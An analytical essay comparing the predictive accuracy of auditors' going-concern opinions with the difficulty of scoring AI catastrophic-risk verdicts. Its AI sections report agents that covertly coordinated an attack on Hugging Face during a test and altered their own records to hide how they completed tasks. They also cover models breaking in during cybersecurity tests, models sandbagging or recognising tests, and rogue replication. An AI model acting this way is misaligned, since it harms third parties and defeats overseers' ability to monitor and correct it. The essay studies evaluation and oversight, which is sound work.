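|---|---|
| 0.45% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 49% |

For a warning of this quality to mean that failure was as likely as survival, about a fifth of all companies would have to fail each year. Better judgment by auditors would help, but with any realistic improvement, most ordinary companies that received a warning would still avoid bankruptcy.

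### Error rates with different denominators

The American count includes 13,810 false alarms, meaning warnings about companies that survived. These make up 98.3 per cent of all warnings, a share that accounting studies often call the "Type I error rate". Statisticians divide false alarms by the number of survivors instead, which gives a false-positive rate of 15.7 per cent. A reader who mistook the accounting figure for the statistical one would think that auditors warned about almost every surviving company.

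Rates of missed failures cause similar confusion because they depend on which opinions are in the denominator. In *Accountability under pressure*, Bosman (2025) studied 572 Dutch bankruptcies between 2012 and 2020 among organisations legally required to have an audit. Only 62 had filed an audit opinion for the year before they failed, and 39 of those opinions (63 per cent) contained no warning. Bosman also divides the 39 by all the clean opinions in the Netherlands over the period, about 138,000, and gets 0.03 per cent.

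The smaller figure is a weak measure of the auditors' skill, because companies given a clean opinion will almost always survive. In the American data, auditors who never issued a warning would have had an "error rate" of only 0.45 per cent by this method, while missing every bankruptcy. The share of failures that auditors missed, 39.9 per cent in the American count, is a better measure of how often bankruptcies came without a warning.

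### Why other studies find that more warned companies fail

Other studies commonly find that 10 to 20 per cent of warned companies fail, roughly six to twelve times the rate in the American count. Much of the difference comes from which companies the researchers include and what they count as failure.

Many researchers include only a company's first warning. Some small companies lose money for years, receive a warning every year and stay in business because their owners keep putting in cash. One such company can add five or ten false alarms to a study that counts every company-year, but at most one to a study limited to first-time warnings.

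Researchers also often restrict their samples to companies already in distress, such as those with recent losses or negative cash flow. This removes thousands of healthy companies and so raises the base rate. At a base rate of 5 per cent, the calculation above would give a failure rate of 17 per cent after a warning. The real figure would probably be lower, because auditors warn about a larger share of the survivors in a distressed sample, which reduces the multiplier.

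How often the opinions prove right also depends on how a study defines failure. Suppose Tarnbrook's bank refuses to extend the loan, then takes control and sells the factory to a rival in November. The shareholders lose everything and most of the staff lose their jobs, but nobody files for bankruptcy. A study that counts only bankruptcies would record the auditor's warning as a false alarm, while one that also counts forced sales and liquidations would record it as coming true within eight months.

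Nogler (1995), in *The Resolution of Auditor Going Concern Opinions*, followed 157 companies that had received going-concern opinions until the doubt about each was resolved by bankruptcy, liquidation, merger or a return to clean opinions. With a one-year cut-off, a company still struggling at the end of the year would have counted as a survivor. If Nogler had looked only for bankruptcies, liquidated companies would have been grouped with those that recovered.

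The Dutch figures show how much the horizon alone can change the score. Bosman compared 2,716 warnings from 2012 to 2018 with later bankruptcies.

| Time after the date of the accounts | Bankruptcies | Running total as a share of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 20 | 0.7% |
| 12 to 24 months | 103 | 4.5% |
| 24 to 36 months | 90 | 7.8% |

More than five times as many companies failed in the second year as in the first. Bosman counts the years from the date of the accounts, and the companies in the sample that filed accounts for their last year took 295 days on average to do so. That left about ten weeks of the first year in which a company could publish a warning and then go bankrupt, so the higher count in the second year does not show that auditors were predicting failure two years ahead.

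The Dutch failure rates are probably too low for another reason. The number of warnings comes from a survey of audit firms, but Bosman used public filings to see which bankrupt companies had received one, and most companies close to bankruptcy stopped filing. For example, Deloitte, the auditor of the clothing company Mexx, privately warned management about the company's survival in June 2014, more than eight months before it went bankrupt. The only accounts Mexx filed in that time were unaudited, so the public record contained no warning from Deloitte for that year.

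### Auditors compared with statistical models

An auditor's warning could predict failure and still add little to what lenders could work out from a company's published accounts. Researchers have therefore compared auditors with statistical models, which usually combine ratios such as debt to assets, or profit to sales, into a single score.

Models did better than auditors in early comparisons. In Altman and McGough's study of 34 bankrupt companies, the model had flagged about four in five, while auditors had raised doubts about fewer than half. But a comparison limited to bankrupt companies leaves out false alarms, so it favors whichever method produces more warnings.

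Hopwood, McKeown and Mutchler (1994) made a fairer comparison in *A Reexamination of Auditor versus Model Accuracy*. They separated financially stressed companies from healthy ones, allowed for how rare bankruptcy is in the wider population, and considered different weights for missed bankruptcies and false alarms. In this comparison, the auditors did no worse than the model, and neither predicted bankruptcy very well.

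Later work has asked whether a warning improves a forecast that already uses other information. In *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?*, Gutierrez, Krupa and colleagues (2020) used American data from 1996 to 2015 to study default, which includes some companies that fail to pay a debt but never enter bankruptcy. Going-concern opinions alone predicted default about as well as a model built from financial ratios. This is quite a good result for the auditors, since an opinion gives only a yes or a no, while a model can rank companies by risk.

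The opinions and the models picked out partly different companies. When Gutierrez and colleagues added the opinions to a model that already used ratios and stock-market data, it correctly predicted 4.4 per cent more defaults, with no increase in missed defaults. The opinions also improved models that used credit ratings or existing estimates of the probability of default.

An increase of 4.4 per cent is small, but the other information in the model was hard to improve on because share prices already reflect the opinions of many investors with money at stake. Auditors can add something because they see documents that investors never see. Tarnbrook's ratios would show a large debt and falling cash, but only someone who had asked the bank for written confirmation would know that it had refused. Gutierrez and colleagues similarly suggest that the opinions summarise a complicated set of conditions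 that the other predictors miss.

Evidence from Japan is similar. Garza-Gomez, Okumura and Salazar (2020), in *Announcements of Going-Concern Problems Among Japanese Firms*, found that such announcements helped to predict bankruptcy and later profitability, even after controlling for other measures of financial distress.

Newer studies use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases without a researcher choosing the formula. Some of these programs learn to predict the auditor's warning instead of the company's failure. A program that did this perfectly would miss every failure the auditors missed, so its accuracy would not show that it could replace them. In *Going concern prediction*, a comparison of several methods, Vuko (2025) describes the auditor's warning as the result of a prediction, a description the standard-setters reject.

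A program trained on actual failures would still raise many false alarms, because few companies go bankrupt. One that flagged 90 per cent of the companies that went bankrupt and only 10 per cent of those that survived would beat the American auditors of 2000 to 2010 on both measures. Applied to the auditors' 88,359 company-years, it would catch about 356 bankruptcies and raise about 8,800 false alarms, so 96 per cent of the companies it flagged would survive. Some studies test their programs on samples with equal numbers of failed and surviving companies. On such a sample, about 90 per cent of the companies flagged by the same program would be ones that failed.

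One practical advantage of a model is that it can report a probability. A lender can treat a company with a 2 per cent chance of default differently from one with a 40 per cent chance, but an auditor might give both the same paragraph. The wording of the warning helps a little in telling them apart. According to *Are going concern issues disclosed in audit reports* (2020), when smaller audit firms cited problems with liquidity or solvency (a shortage of cash or too much debt), their clients were more likely to go bankrupt later.

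### Banks

American auditors have treated banks very differently from other companies. *Auditor Expertise and Bank Failure* (2025) examined 414 publicly traded American banks from 2002 to 2023 (4,992 bank-years). Of the banks with warnings, 65.2 per cent did not fail within twelve months, and 89.7 per cent of the banks that failed had received no warning. The failure rate in the sample was 3.1 per cent.

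These percentages imply about 155 failures and 46 warnings, with 16 banks in both groups. Auditors therefore missed about 139 of the failures. About 35 per cent of the banks they warned about failed, which means about two false alarms for each correct warning, compared with 58 in the wider American count. Auditors also warned less often, in fewer than 1 per cent of bank-years, compared with 16 per cent of company-years in the wider count.

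Part of the contrast comes from the base rate, which was about seven times as high for the banks. But the auditors also seem to have warned only in the most extreme cases. They may have been cautious because publicly doubting a bank can make depositors rush to withdraw their money. Banks can also collapse faster than most companies, which makes an annual report poorly suited to warning of a collapse. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, closed in March 2023 after large numbers of depositors lost confidence and withdrew their money.

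A third of bank auditors' warnings came true, but the auditors missed nine failures in ten. Saving warnings for the worst cases can produce both results, so neither figure shows that these auditors were better or worse. Whether that approach is sensible depends on how much harm an unexpected bank failure does compared with a false alarm, which neither percentage measures.

### The pandemic and after

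In 2020, Dutch auditors had to judge whether companies would survive lockdowns of unknown length. According to Bosman's figures, they issued warnings in 10.6 per cent of audits for that year, up from 3.1 per cent in 2019. The bankruptcies that Bosman identified among audited organisations halved over the same period, from 70 to 35. Total Dutch bankruptcies also fell, from 3,209 to 2,703, as government support kept many companies open.

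Scoring the opinions as predictions would show a large increase in false alarms. But the doubts were reasonable at the time, and they applied to thousands of companies whose fortunes depended on the same few government decisions. When one event can save or ruin so many companies at once, a single year's score is very weak evidence about the auditors' judgment. This does not affect Bosman's results, because all 2,716 warnings in that comparison date from before the pandemic.

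The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, later asked audit firms for data on clients that went bankrupt between 2021 and 2024. The AFM's *Exploratory study on addressing going concern in statutory audits* (2025) covers 50 of these clients. The auditor's final opinion contained a warning in 46 per cent of cases. Among companies whose final opinion came less than a year before bankruptcy, the figure was 60 per cent, which the regulator compares with 37 per cent for 2012 to 2020.

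The AFM sees this as an upward trend and wants it to continue. The improvement may be real, but the evidence is weak. With no more than 50 companies, a few different decisions would noticeably change the result. The earlier figure came from public filings and the later one from the audit firms. Both leave out companies that stopped being audited before they failed. The AFM's figures don't include the number of warned companies that survived, so they can't show whether auditors became better at identifying companies that would fail or just issued more warnings.

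### British companies that collapsed without a warning

The most widely reported recent count in Britain shows auditors doing much worse. *Reward for failure* (Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Audit Reform Lab at the University of Sheffield, examined the 250 largest publicly traded companies that went into liquidation between 2010 and 2022. Only about a quarter had received a going-concern warning, or some other change to the standard opinion, in the auditor's report on their last audited accounts.

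Some of the missed cases look hard to excuse. In their final published accounts, 66 of the companies had debts greater than their assets, and auditors had warned about only 26 of them. Of those 66, 39 had also made a loss for the year, and auditors had warned about only 20 of these. A lack of information doesn't seem to explain the missing warnings, since auditors gave a qualified or adverse opinion, or declined to give one, in just eight of the 250 cases.

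But 60 per cent of the companies had reported no loss in their last accounts. Some may have collapsed because of later events, and others may have published accounts that hid their real condition. Brackley and colleagues accept that unforeseen events or misleading information from directors can excuse an auditor, but they regard such cases as exceptional. They think the threshold for a warning should be low, because an unnecessary warning does less harm than a missed one.

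Their count can't settle that argument, because it includes only companies that collapsed. An auditor who warned about every client would get a perfect score. To judge whether a lower threshold would be worthwhile, we would need to know how many false alarms it would take to catch the failures that auditors missed. That depends on how many surviving British companies looked just as weak, and the American count suggests there could be many.

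The British figure of 25 per cent is also not directly comparable with the American 60 per cent. A British company's last audited accounts could be well over a year old when the company entered liquidation, and the AFM's figures show that the share of failures with a warning falls when researchers include older opinions. The British count covers only large companies.

Brackley and colleagues also describe a review of 30 companies by the Financial Reporting Council, the British audit regulator. The regulator found that some companies had assessed a period that ended just before a large debt repayment, as in the version of the Tarnbrook example with a loan due in February.

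The ICAEW objected that the Sheffield report paid too little attention to company directors and to the government's decision to abandon audit reforms. Those are fair points about who is to blame for corporate collapses, but they do not explain why auditors warned about only half of the companies that were making losses and owed more than their assets were worth.

### Large and small audit firms

Four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audit most of the world's largest companies. Geiger and Rama (2006) used eleven years of American data to test whether these "Big Four" firms were more accurate than their smaller competitors. They found that the Big Four had lower rates of both false alarms and missed failures, but that there was no significant difference between the next tier of national firms and small local ones.

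An audit firm can miss fewer failures by issuing more warnings, but it will normally raise more false alarms. The large firms did better on both measures, which suggests that they were better at telling which troubled companies would fail. They may have had more expertise, or clients whose records and prospects were easier to assess. The second explanation is hard to rule out because companies do not choose their auditors at random.

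*There's No Place Like Home* reports that smaller American audit firms were up to 6 per cent more likely to issue a first-time warning if they were in a state where such warnings had been common the year before. The additional warnings increased false alarms without reducing missed failures. State economic conditions did not seem to explain the pattern, and the study suggests that psychological factors may be responsible. Regulators and researchers who treat a higher warning rate as a sign of a more rigorous auditor would have misjudged these firms.

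In predicting bank failures, an auditor's local knowledge seems to have mattered more than its size. *Auditor Expertise and Bank Failure* measured expertise by an audit firm's share of the banking market and its portfolio of bank clients, both nationally and within each state. State-level specialists had lower rates of both missed failures and false alarms. Larger firms also missed fewer failures, but they did not have significantly fewer false alarms.

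In the British figures, the Big Four varied widely, and EY had warned only slightly more often than the smaller firms. KPMG had warned about 38 per cent of its clients that collapsed, Deloitte about 36 per cent, PwC about 23 per cent and EY about 20 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for all the smaller firms together. But Brackley and colleagues caution that KPMG and Deloitte had audited weaker companies, whose troubles were easier to see. More than 40 per cent of Deloitte's clients in the sample had debts greater than their assets, compared with 24 per cent of EY's, so the failures of EY's clients may have been harder to predict.

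## Whether the accuracy of AI risk verdicts can be measured

Researchers could check going-concern opinions against outcomes because companies fail fairly often. The American record from 2000 to 2010 contained 396 bankruptcies, and for each one a researcher could look up whether the auditor had given a warning. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that Anthropic and METR give verdicts on, so there are no cases to check for a prior warning. The verdicts may all be right, or they could be badly wrong without anyone having found out.

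### How long a clean record would have to be

Suppose a developer claims that the risk of catastrophe is below 1 per cent per model-year, meaning one model in use for one year, and its evidence is that nothing terrible has happened so far. If the true risk is p, and each model-year is independent of the others, the chance of a clean record over n model-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value they can't reject is the 95 per cent upper bound:

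(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To lower the bound to 1 per cent, the developer needs about 300 model-years without a catastrophe.

| Model-years without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the risk per model-year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the whole industry kept 20 advanced models in use, it would take 15 years to collect 300 model-years, and 150 years to collect enough to support a claim that the yearly risk is below 0.1 per cent. A short record without incidents isn't evidence of high risk either, because we would expect ten model-years to pass without one whether the risk was one in fifty or one in a million.

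Auditing researchers would have had the same problem with a small sample. At the American base rate of 0.45 per cent, a researcher who followed 50 company-years would have had about an 80 per cent chance of seeing no bankruptcies, and would have learned almost nothing about whether the warnings were accurate.

### Why 300 model-years would still mislead

The formula assumes that, given the general rate of failure, each model's behaviour is independent of the others'. But a developer often trains several models with similar data and methods, and monitors them with the same system. If that system misses a kind of bad behaviour in one model, it will probably miss it in the others. Suppose the 300 model-years came from 30 families of ten closely related models, and each family would succeed or fail together. The developer would then have only 30 independent cases, and the upper bound would be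 about 10 per cent instead of 1.

The models also keep changing. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the length of software task that the best models could complete doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, the best models can complete tasks nearly four times as long as the best models of a year earlier could. Most of a long safety record would therefore come from models much weaker than the one people are worried about.

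In an extreme case, 299 model-years might carry almost no risk while the newest model has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year. The record would still be clean half the time, and the formula would then give an upper bound of 1 per cent for a group that included this model. Companies differ too, but a researcher with 88,359 company-years can compare companies of similar size and debt, whereas a few dozen models are too few for that kind of comparison.

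### Models withheld after a warning

A company that receives a going-concern opinion usually keeps operating, so researchers can see whether it fails. But a developer may decide not to release a model after a serious warning about it. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after poor results in alignment tests, so the public will never see how it would have behaved in ordinary use.

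This biases the record in one direction. For example, if an evaluator assesses 100 models and warns about 20, and the developers withhold all 20, the record can show deployment outcomes only for the other 80.

| | Would cause serious harm if released | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, so withheld | 10 | 10 |
| No warning, so released | 2 | 78 |

Outsiders see only the bottom row. They would count two missed failures and no successful warnings, although the evaluator had identified 10 of the 12 dangerous models. They wouldn't see the ten false alarms either. The bottom row does contain some information, because an evaluator who warned about 20 models at random would have let about ten dangerous ones through. But we could make that comparison only if we knew how many dangerous models there were to begin with.

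If a developer withholds a model because it appears dangerous, nobody learns whether releasing it would have caused harm. A lender has the same problem with applicants it turns down. The lender could solve it by lending to a few of them anyway and seeing who repays, but nobody should release apparently dangerous models just to get better statistics.

When a developer withholds a model from the public but uses it internally, there is still some evidence about whether the warning was right. METR pointed out in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that automated research and "rogue replication", in which models spread copies of themselves outside human control, could become dangerous before any public release. An incident inside the company could therefore show that a warning was right, if the company noticed and reported it. If the developer adds safeguards and releases the model, a year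 without incidents might mean that the warning was wrong or that the safeguards worked.

### What capability tests can establish

Without outcomes to count, evaluators depend heavily on tests of what a model can do. A model that completes a task has at least the ability the task requires, but a failure may mean either that the model has reached its limit or that the evaluator set the model up badly.

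*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) illustrates this asymmetry with an example from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo solved 5 per cent of a certain class of problem. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it solved 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. An evaluator who had taken the first score as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of 20.

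The problem is worse for misalignment than for misuse. To judge whether criminals could misuse a model, evaluators only have to be better than the criminals at getting results from it, but to judge what a misaligned model could do on its own initiative, they have to come close to the true limit of its abilities. A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), listed further assumptions in a verdict of safety, including that evaluators have thought of every serious route to harm and that a model which fails the test task couldn't succeed at the dangerous one. It also noted that evaluators had no track record of forecasting what future models would be able to do.

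Since then, evaluators have also begun to run out of tasks that are hard enough. METR can't estimate a model's time horizon without some tasks that are too hard for the model. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's collection, so few were left to show its upper limit. METR's central estimate of its time horizon was about 12 hours of human work, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

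In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that it was "not able to upper-bound" the model's capabilities with them. It still concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. To reach that conclusion, it had to consider more than the scores, including the trend across earlier models, a little information from Anthropic, and some poor choices the model made in an open-ended research task. This evidence is reasonable to use, but it makes the verdict harder to check than a test score.

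METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one new task in which models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers. The staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

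These results again put a rough upper limit on what the models can do, since they include tasks at which the models fail. But marking the answers takes judgment, so the limit depends on the markers as well as on how well they set up the model. When METR (2026) published its verdict on the newer Mythos 5.2 that month, it was still "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research.

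Evaluation awareness is a more basic difficulty. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or, as Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024, deliberately perform badly to hide a dangerous ability. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute agree that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the institute's cybersecurity scenario. They disagree about whether the cause was better training or recognition of the test, and the score would look the same either way. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, argued more generally that the tools for detecting misaligned models are getting worse as the models improve. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which sells some of those tools, but the UK dispute is a good example of the problem.

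### The incidents of summer 2026

An incident in July 2026 came closer to testing the verdicts in practice. From 9 to 13 July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents also experimented with altering their own records to hide how they had completed tasks. OpenAI said the models had been running with reduced safeguards.

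Anthropic then disclosed the four break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests. In August, the UK institute reported on its own test of Mythos 5. The model was deliberately given internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

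When these events began, Anthropic's published rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment was still "very low", as stated in its February report. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so none of them contradicts that rating. Even ten times as many incidents that summer would not have contradicted it, provided that nothing catastrophic happened, which makes the rating difficult to prove wrong.

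The incidents are more useful for checking the reasoning behind the rating. One of Anthropic's four cases dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had not yet found it when METR expressed its reservation in March about undetected misbehaviour by Opus 4.6. The reservation was therefore correct, whether or not METR was right to agree that the risk was very low.

The same case complicates Anthropic's claim that its models are poor at hiding what they do. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, which fits the claim. But the January incident shows that a model's actions can go undetected even when it doesn't try to hide them. It went unnoticed for about seven months because the company's first search left out the transcripts that contained it.

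Any rate we calculate for the incidents depends almost entirely on what we divide by. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The UK institute's figure is more than one in five. All three rates come from tests or internal records, and the incidents happened with safeguards off, so none of them measures how often a released model would do the same thing for an ordinary customer.

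Evidence about small incidents should change an estimate of the risk of large ones. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent and a 5 per cent chance that it is 5 per cent. The overall estimate is then about 0.35 per cent. If the small incidents are four times as likely in the more dangerous case, the chance of being in that case rises from 5 to about 17 per cent, and the overall estimate rises to about 0.95 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the real disagreement is about the factor of four. An evaluator would choose a factor close to one if they thought the incidents came mainly from badly configured tests, and a much higher one if they thought the incidents revealed a general willingness to ignore limits.

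In the spring, METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small, unauthorised "rogue deployment", a verdict it restates in its *Progress Report* (2026). This verdict was easier to compare with events. A few months later, hundreds of OpenAI agents were secretly cooperating in an attack, which looks like a success for METR. A strict scorer could object that OpenAI had started those agents itself for a test, so perhaps they were authorised agents doing unauthorised things. The verdict also applied to February and March, and "plausibly" would have been compatible with nothing happening.

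People who follow AI closely disagree about how surprising the Hugging Face attack was. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had led the research group Epoch AI to expect models capable of such an attack. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had got badly wrong when she began investigating it, starting with its scale, as she had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately. The accounts are compatible because Barry is writing about what models were able to do and Cotra about what they did. Capability tests seem to have fairly indicated that models could carry out such an attack, but an evaluator relying on them alone would have had little reason to expect 700 agents to organise themselves.

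### Outcomes that can be scored sooner

Catastrophes are too rare to score forecasts against, so evaluators could build a record by forecasting more common events, such as lesser incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents escaped from tests, made up results or did things that their users did not want. If such events were independent and came at a steady rate, 44 would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 30 per cent. An evaluator could forecast how many serious incidents a developer would have in the next six months, and anyone could then check the forecast against the actual number.

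The count would depend on how thoroughly someone looked, though. A developer that searched its records carefully would report more incidents than a careless one, and might appear more dangerous. Any score calculated before August would have omitted the January incident. METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, which would help. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) makes the related argument that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed from AI systems. Forecasts would also be fairer if they specified how many runs would be searched, and how.

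Another possibility is to forecast when a model or a developer will cross a defined threshold. But Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress, depends partly on judgment. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the rule as met if Anthropic observes "or expects" that pace and AI automation is a plausible cause. Around the beginning of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while METR and Cotra were judging that it might already have done so. Someone who had forecast the date would not have known whether the forecast was right.

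Forecasts about the next generation of models have come closest to proper scoring. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance that it would be above about 40. On 5 March, with Opus 4.6 already estimated at 12 hours, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative. She could see this within two months because she had given numbers and a date. But METR's interval for that estimate, 5.3 to 66 hours, was wider than the range between her low and high guesses, so it might have been impossible to tell whether a missed forecast was due to bad luck or poor forecasting.

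Better statistics can improve the measurement a little. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's estimates from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the difficulty for AI hardly rose with length, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Anyone who extrapolated the early progress in a straight line would have misjudged later progress. The new estimates predicted which tasks each system would solve more accurately than the old ones did, and Fithian had thousands of pairs of systems and tasks on which to score those predictions.

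METR has also issued a verdict with a fixed horizon. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took an earlier assessment of the danger from further development and extended it to the next six months, "absent a trend break". This is much closer to a going-concern opinion than a verdict of "low" risk is, but the condition could make it impossible to score. If the faster progress that METR later found at Anthropic counts as a trend break, and if OpenAI's progress was similar, the verdict may have lapsed before the six months were over.

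Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make a bolder forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. After METR's study appeared, they all predicted that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. If that holds, we will know by the end of 2027 whether they were right.

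A good record on any of these substitutes would show that an evaluator understands current models and is honest about uncertainty. It would be weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the ability to cause one might appear alongside the expected warning signs or without them. Barnett and Thiergart raised this objection to early-warning thresholds, and it applies equally to forecasts. I would still trust an evaluator with a good record on small incidents more than one with no record.

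### Words and numbers

Most verdicts on AI models use words rather than probabilities. In June, METR thought Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to automate research projects of several weeks. In November, it was "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. METR may have become less confident, or it may have been answering a slightly different question. If it had given a 5 per cent chance in June and a 15 per cent chance in November, readers could at least have seen how far its view had moved.

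Numbers also make scoring possible. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an incident occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 60 per cent chance scores 0.16 and one who gave it 20 per cent scores 0.64. Over many forecasts, people score best by stating the probabilities they believe. A forecast of "unlikely" can't be scored until someone decides what probability the word meant, and people will disagree about that if the forecast looks wrong afterwards.

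Even if evaluators gave numerical probabilities of catastrophe, their accuracy could not be measured quickly. If one evaluator put the risk at 0.1 per cent per model-year and another put it at 1 per cent, ten model-years without a catastrophe would favour the first by only about 1.09 to 1. After 300 such model-years the ratio would be about 15 to 1, which is strong evidence, but obtaining it would again require a long wait and the doubtful assumption of independence.

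Evaluators can reasonably object that a figure such as "0.3 per cent" suggests a precision that nobody has. A range such as 0.05 to 2 per cent would be more honest, and still far more informative than "low". Auditors have managed without numbers only because they issued so many warnings with the same wording that researchers could work out the probability afterwards. In the American count, "substantial doubt" meant a 1.7 per cent chance of bankruptcy within a year. There are far too few AI verdicts to work out what "low" means in the same way, so readers will have a number only if the evaluator gives one.

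## Why auditors hold back going-concern opinions

A risk verdict can also mislead because the assessor saw the danger but chose not to publish a warning. Some of the bankruptcies that American auditors did not warn about between 2000 and 2010 may have been impossible to foresee. In other cases, the auditor may have had serious doubts but kept quiet, since a warning can upset the client who pays the fee. The published report is the same either way, so researchers have looked for situations where auditors' incentives changed but their ability to judge a company did not.

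### The auditor's two costs

Suppose an auditor cares only about money. A false alarm costs the auditor Ca, mainly because an angry client may leave. A missed failure costs Cb, through lawsuits from investors and a damaged reputation. Correct opinions cost nothing extra, which is reasonable even for a correct warning, because a bankrupt client would have stopped paying fees anyway. If the company's chance of failing is p, then:

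expected cost of a warning = (1 − p) × Ca

expected cost of a clean opinion = p × Cb

Warning is cheaper when p × Cb is greater than (1 − p) × Ca, which rearranges to:

p > Ca ÷ (Ca + Cb)

Suppose Tarnbrook has a 25 per cent chance of failing, and that losing it as a client would cost its auditor $1 million. If a missed failure would cost $9 million, the auditor should warn about any company with more than a 10 per cent chance of failing, and Tarnbrook gets a warning. If a missed failure would cost only $1.5 million, the threshold rises to 40 per cent and Tarnbrook gets a clean opinion, even though the auditor has the same evidence and the same estimate of the risk.

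An auditor that cared only about the public could use the same formula but substitute the public's costs for its own. But the two sets of costs differ. Lenders and employees lose a great deal when a company fails without warning, while the auditor bears only the part of that loss that reaches it through lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

The American count gives a rough idea of how much worse auditors would have to consider a missed bankruptcy than a false alarm. Only 1.7 per cent of the companies they warned went bankrupt. If auditors warned every client above the same probability of failure, and counted only bankruptcy as failure, that threshold was at most 1.7 per cent. They would then have had to consider a missed bankruptcy at least 58 times as bad as a false alarm, which doesn't seem like reluctance to warn. Yet they missed 158 bankruptcies, so either they used a higher threshold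 for some clients or those companies looked safe.

### Lawsuits

In 1995 the US Congress reduced the cost to auditors of missing a company's failure. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act made it harder for investors to bring class actions against auditors, and generally limited the damages an auditor paid to its own share of the blame. If this cut the cost of missing Tarnbrook's failure from $9 million to $4 million, the auditor's threshold for issuing a going-concern opinion would rise from a 10 per cent chance of failure to 20 per cent.

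*The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* (Geiger, 2001) summarises research by Geiger and K. Raghunandan on 383 public companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. Auditors had warned about 59 per cent of these companies before the Act and about 45 per cent after it. After allowing for company size, financial stress and loan defaults, Geiger and Raghunandan still found that auditors were less likely to warn once the Act was in force. The drop came among companies under low stress, where auditors had more leeway, as the cost rule predicts. A company with a 60 per cent chance of failing is far above the threshold for a warning under either law, but one with a 15 per cent chance would get a warning under the old law and not under the new one.

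The fall in warnings also affected companies that survived. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002, *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment*) studied 1,871 financially stressed companies, whether or not they later failed. Warnings were less likely in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and even less likely in 1999–2000. The second fall is harder to attribute to a law passed in 1995, unless auditors took years to learn how much it protected them. The late 1990s were also boom years, when weak companies could raise money more easily.

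Large audit firms seem to have reduced their warnings the most after the Act. Francis and Krishnan found that large and small firms both warned less, with a bigger drop at the large ones, according to *Going-Concern Decisions and the Global Financial Crisis*, a survey of this research by Rickling, Bitter and West (2020). Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2006) found a drop only at the large firms. Large firms have more money for investors to sue for, so they had more to gain from the Act.

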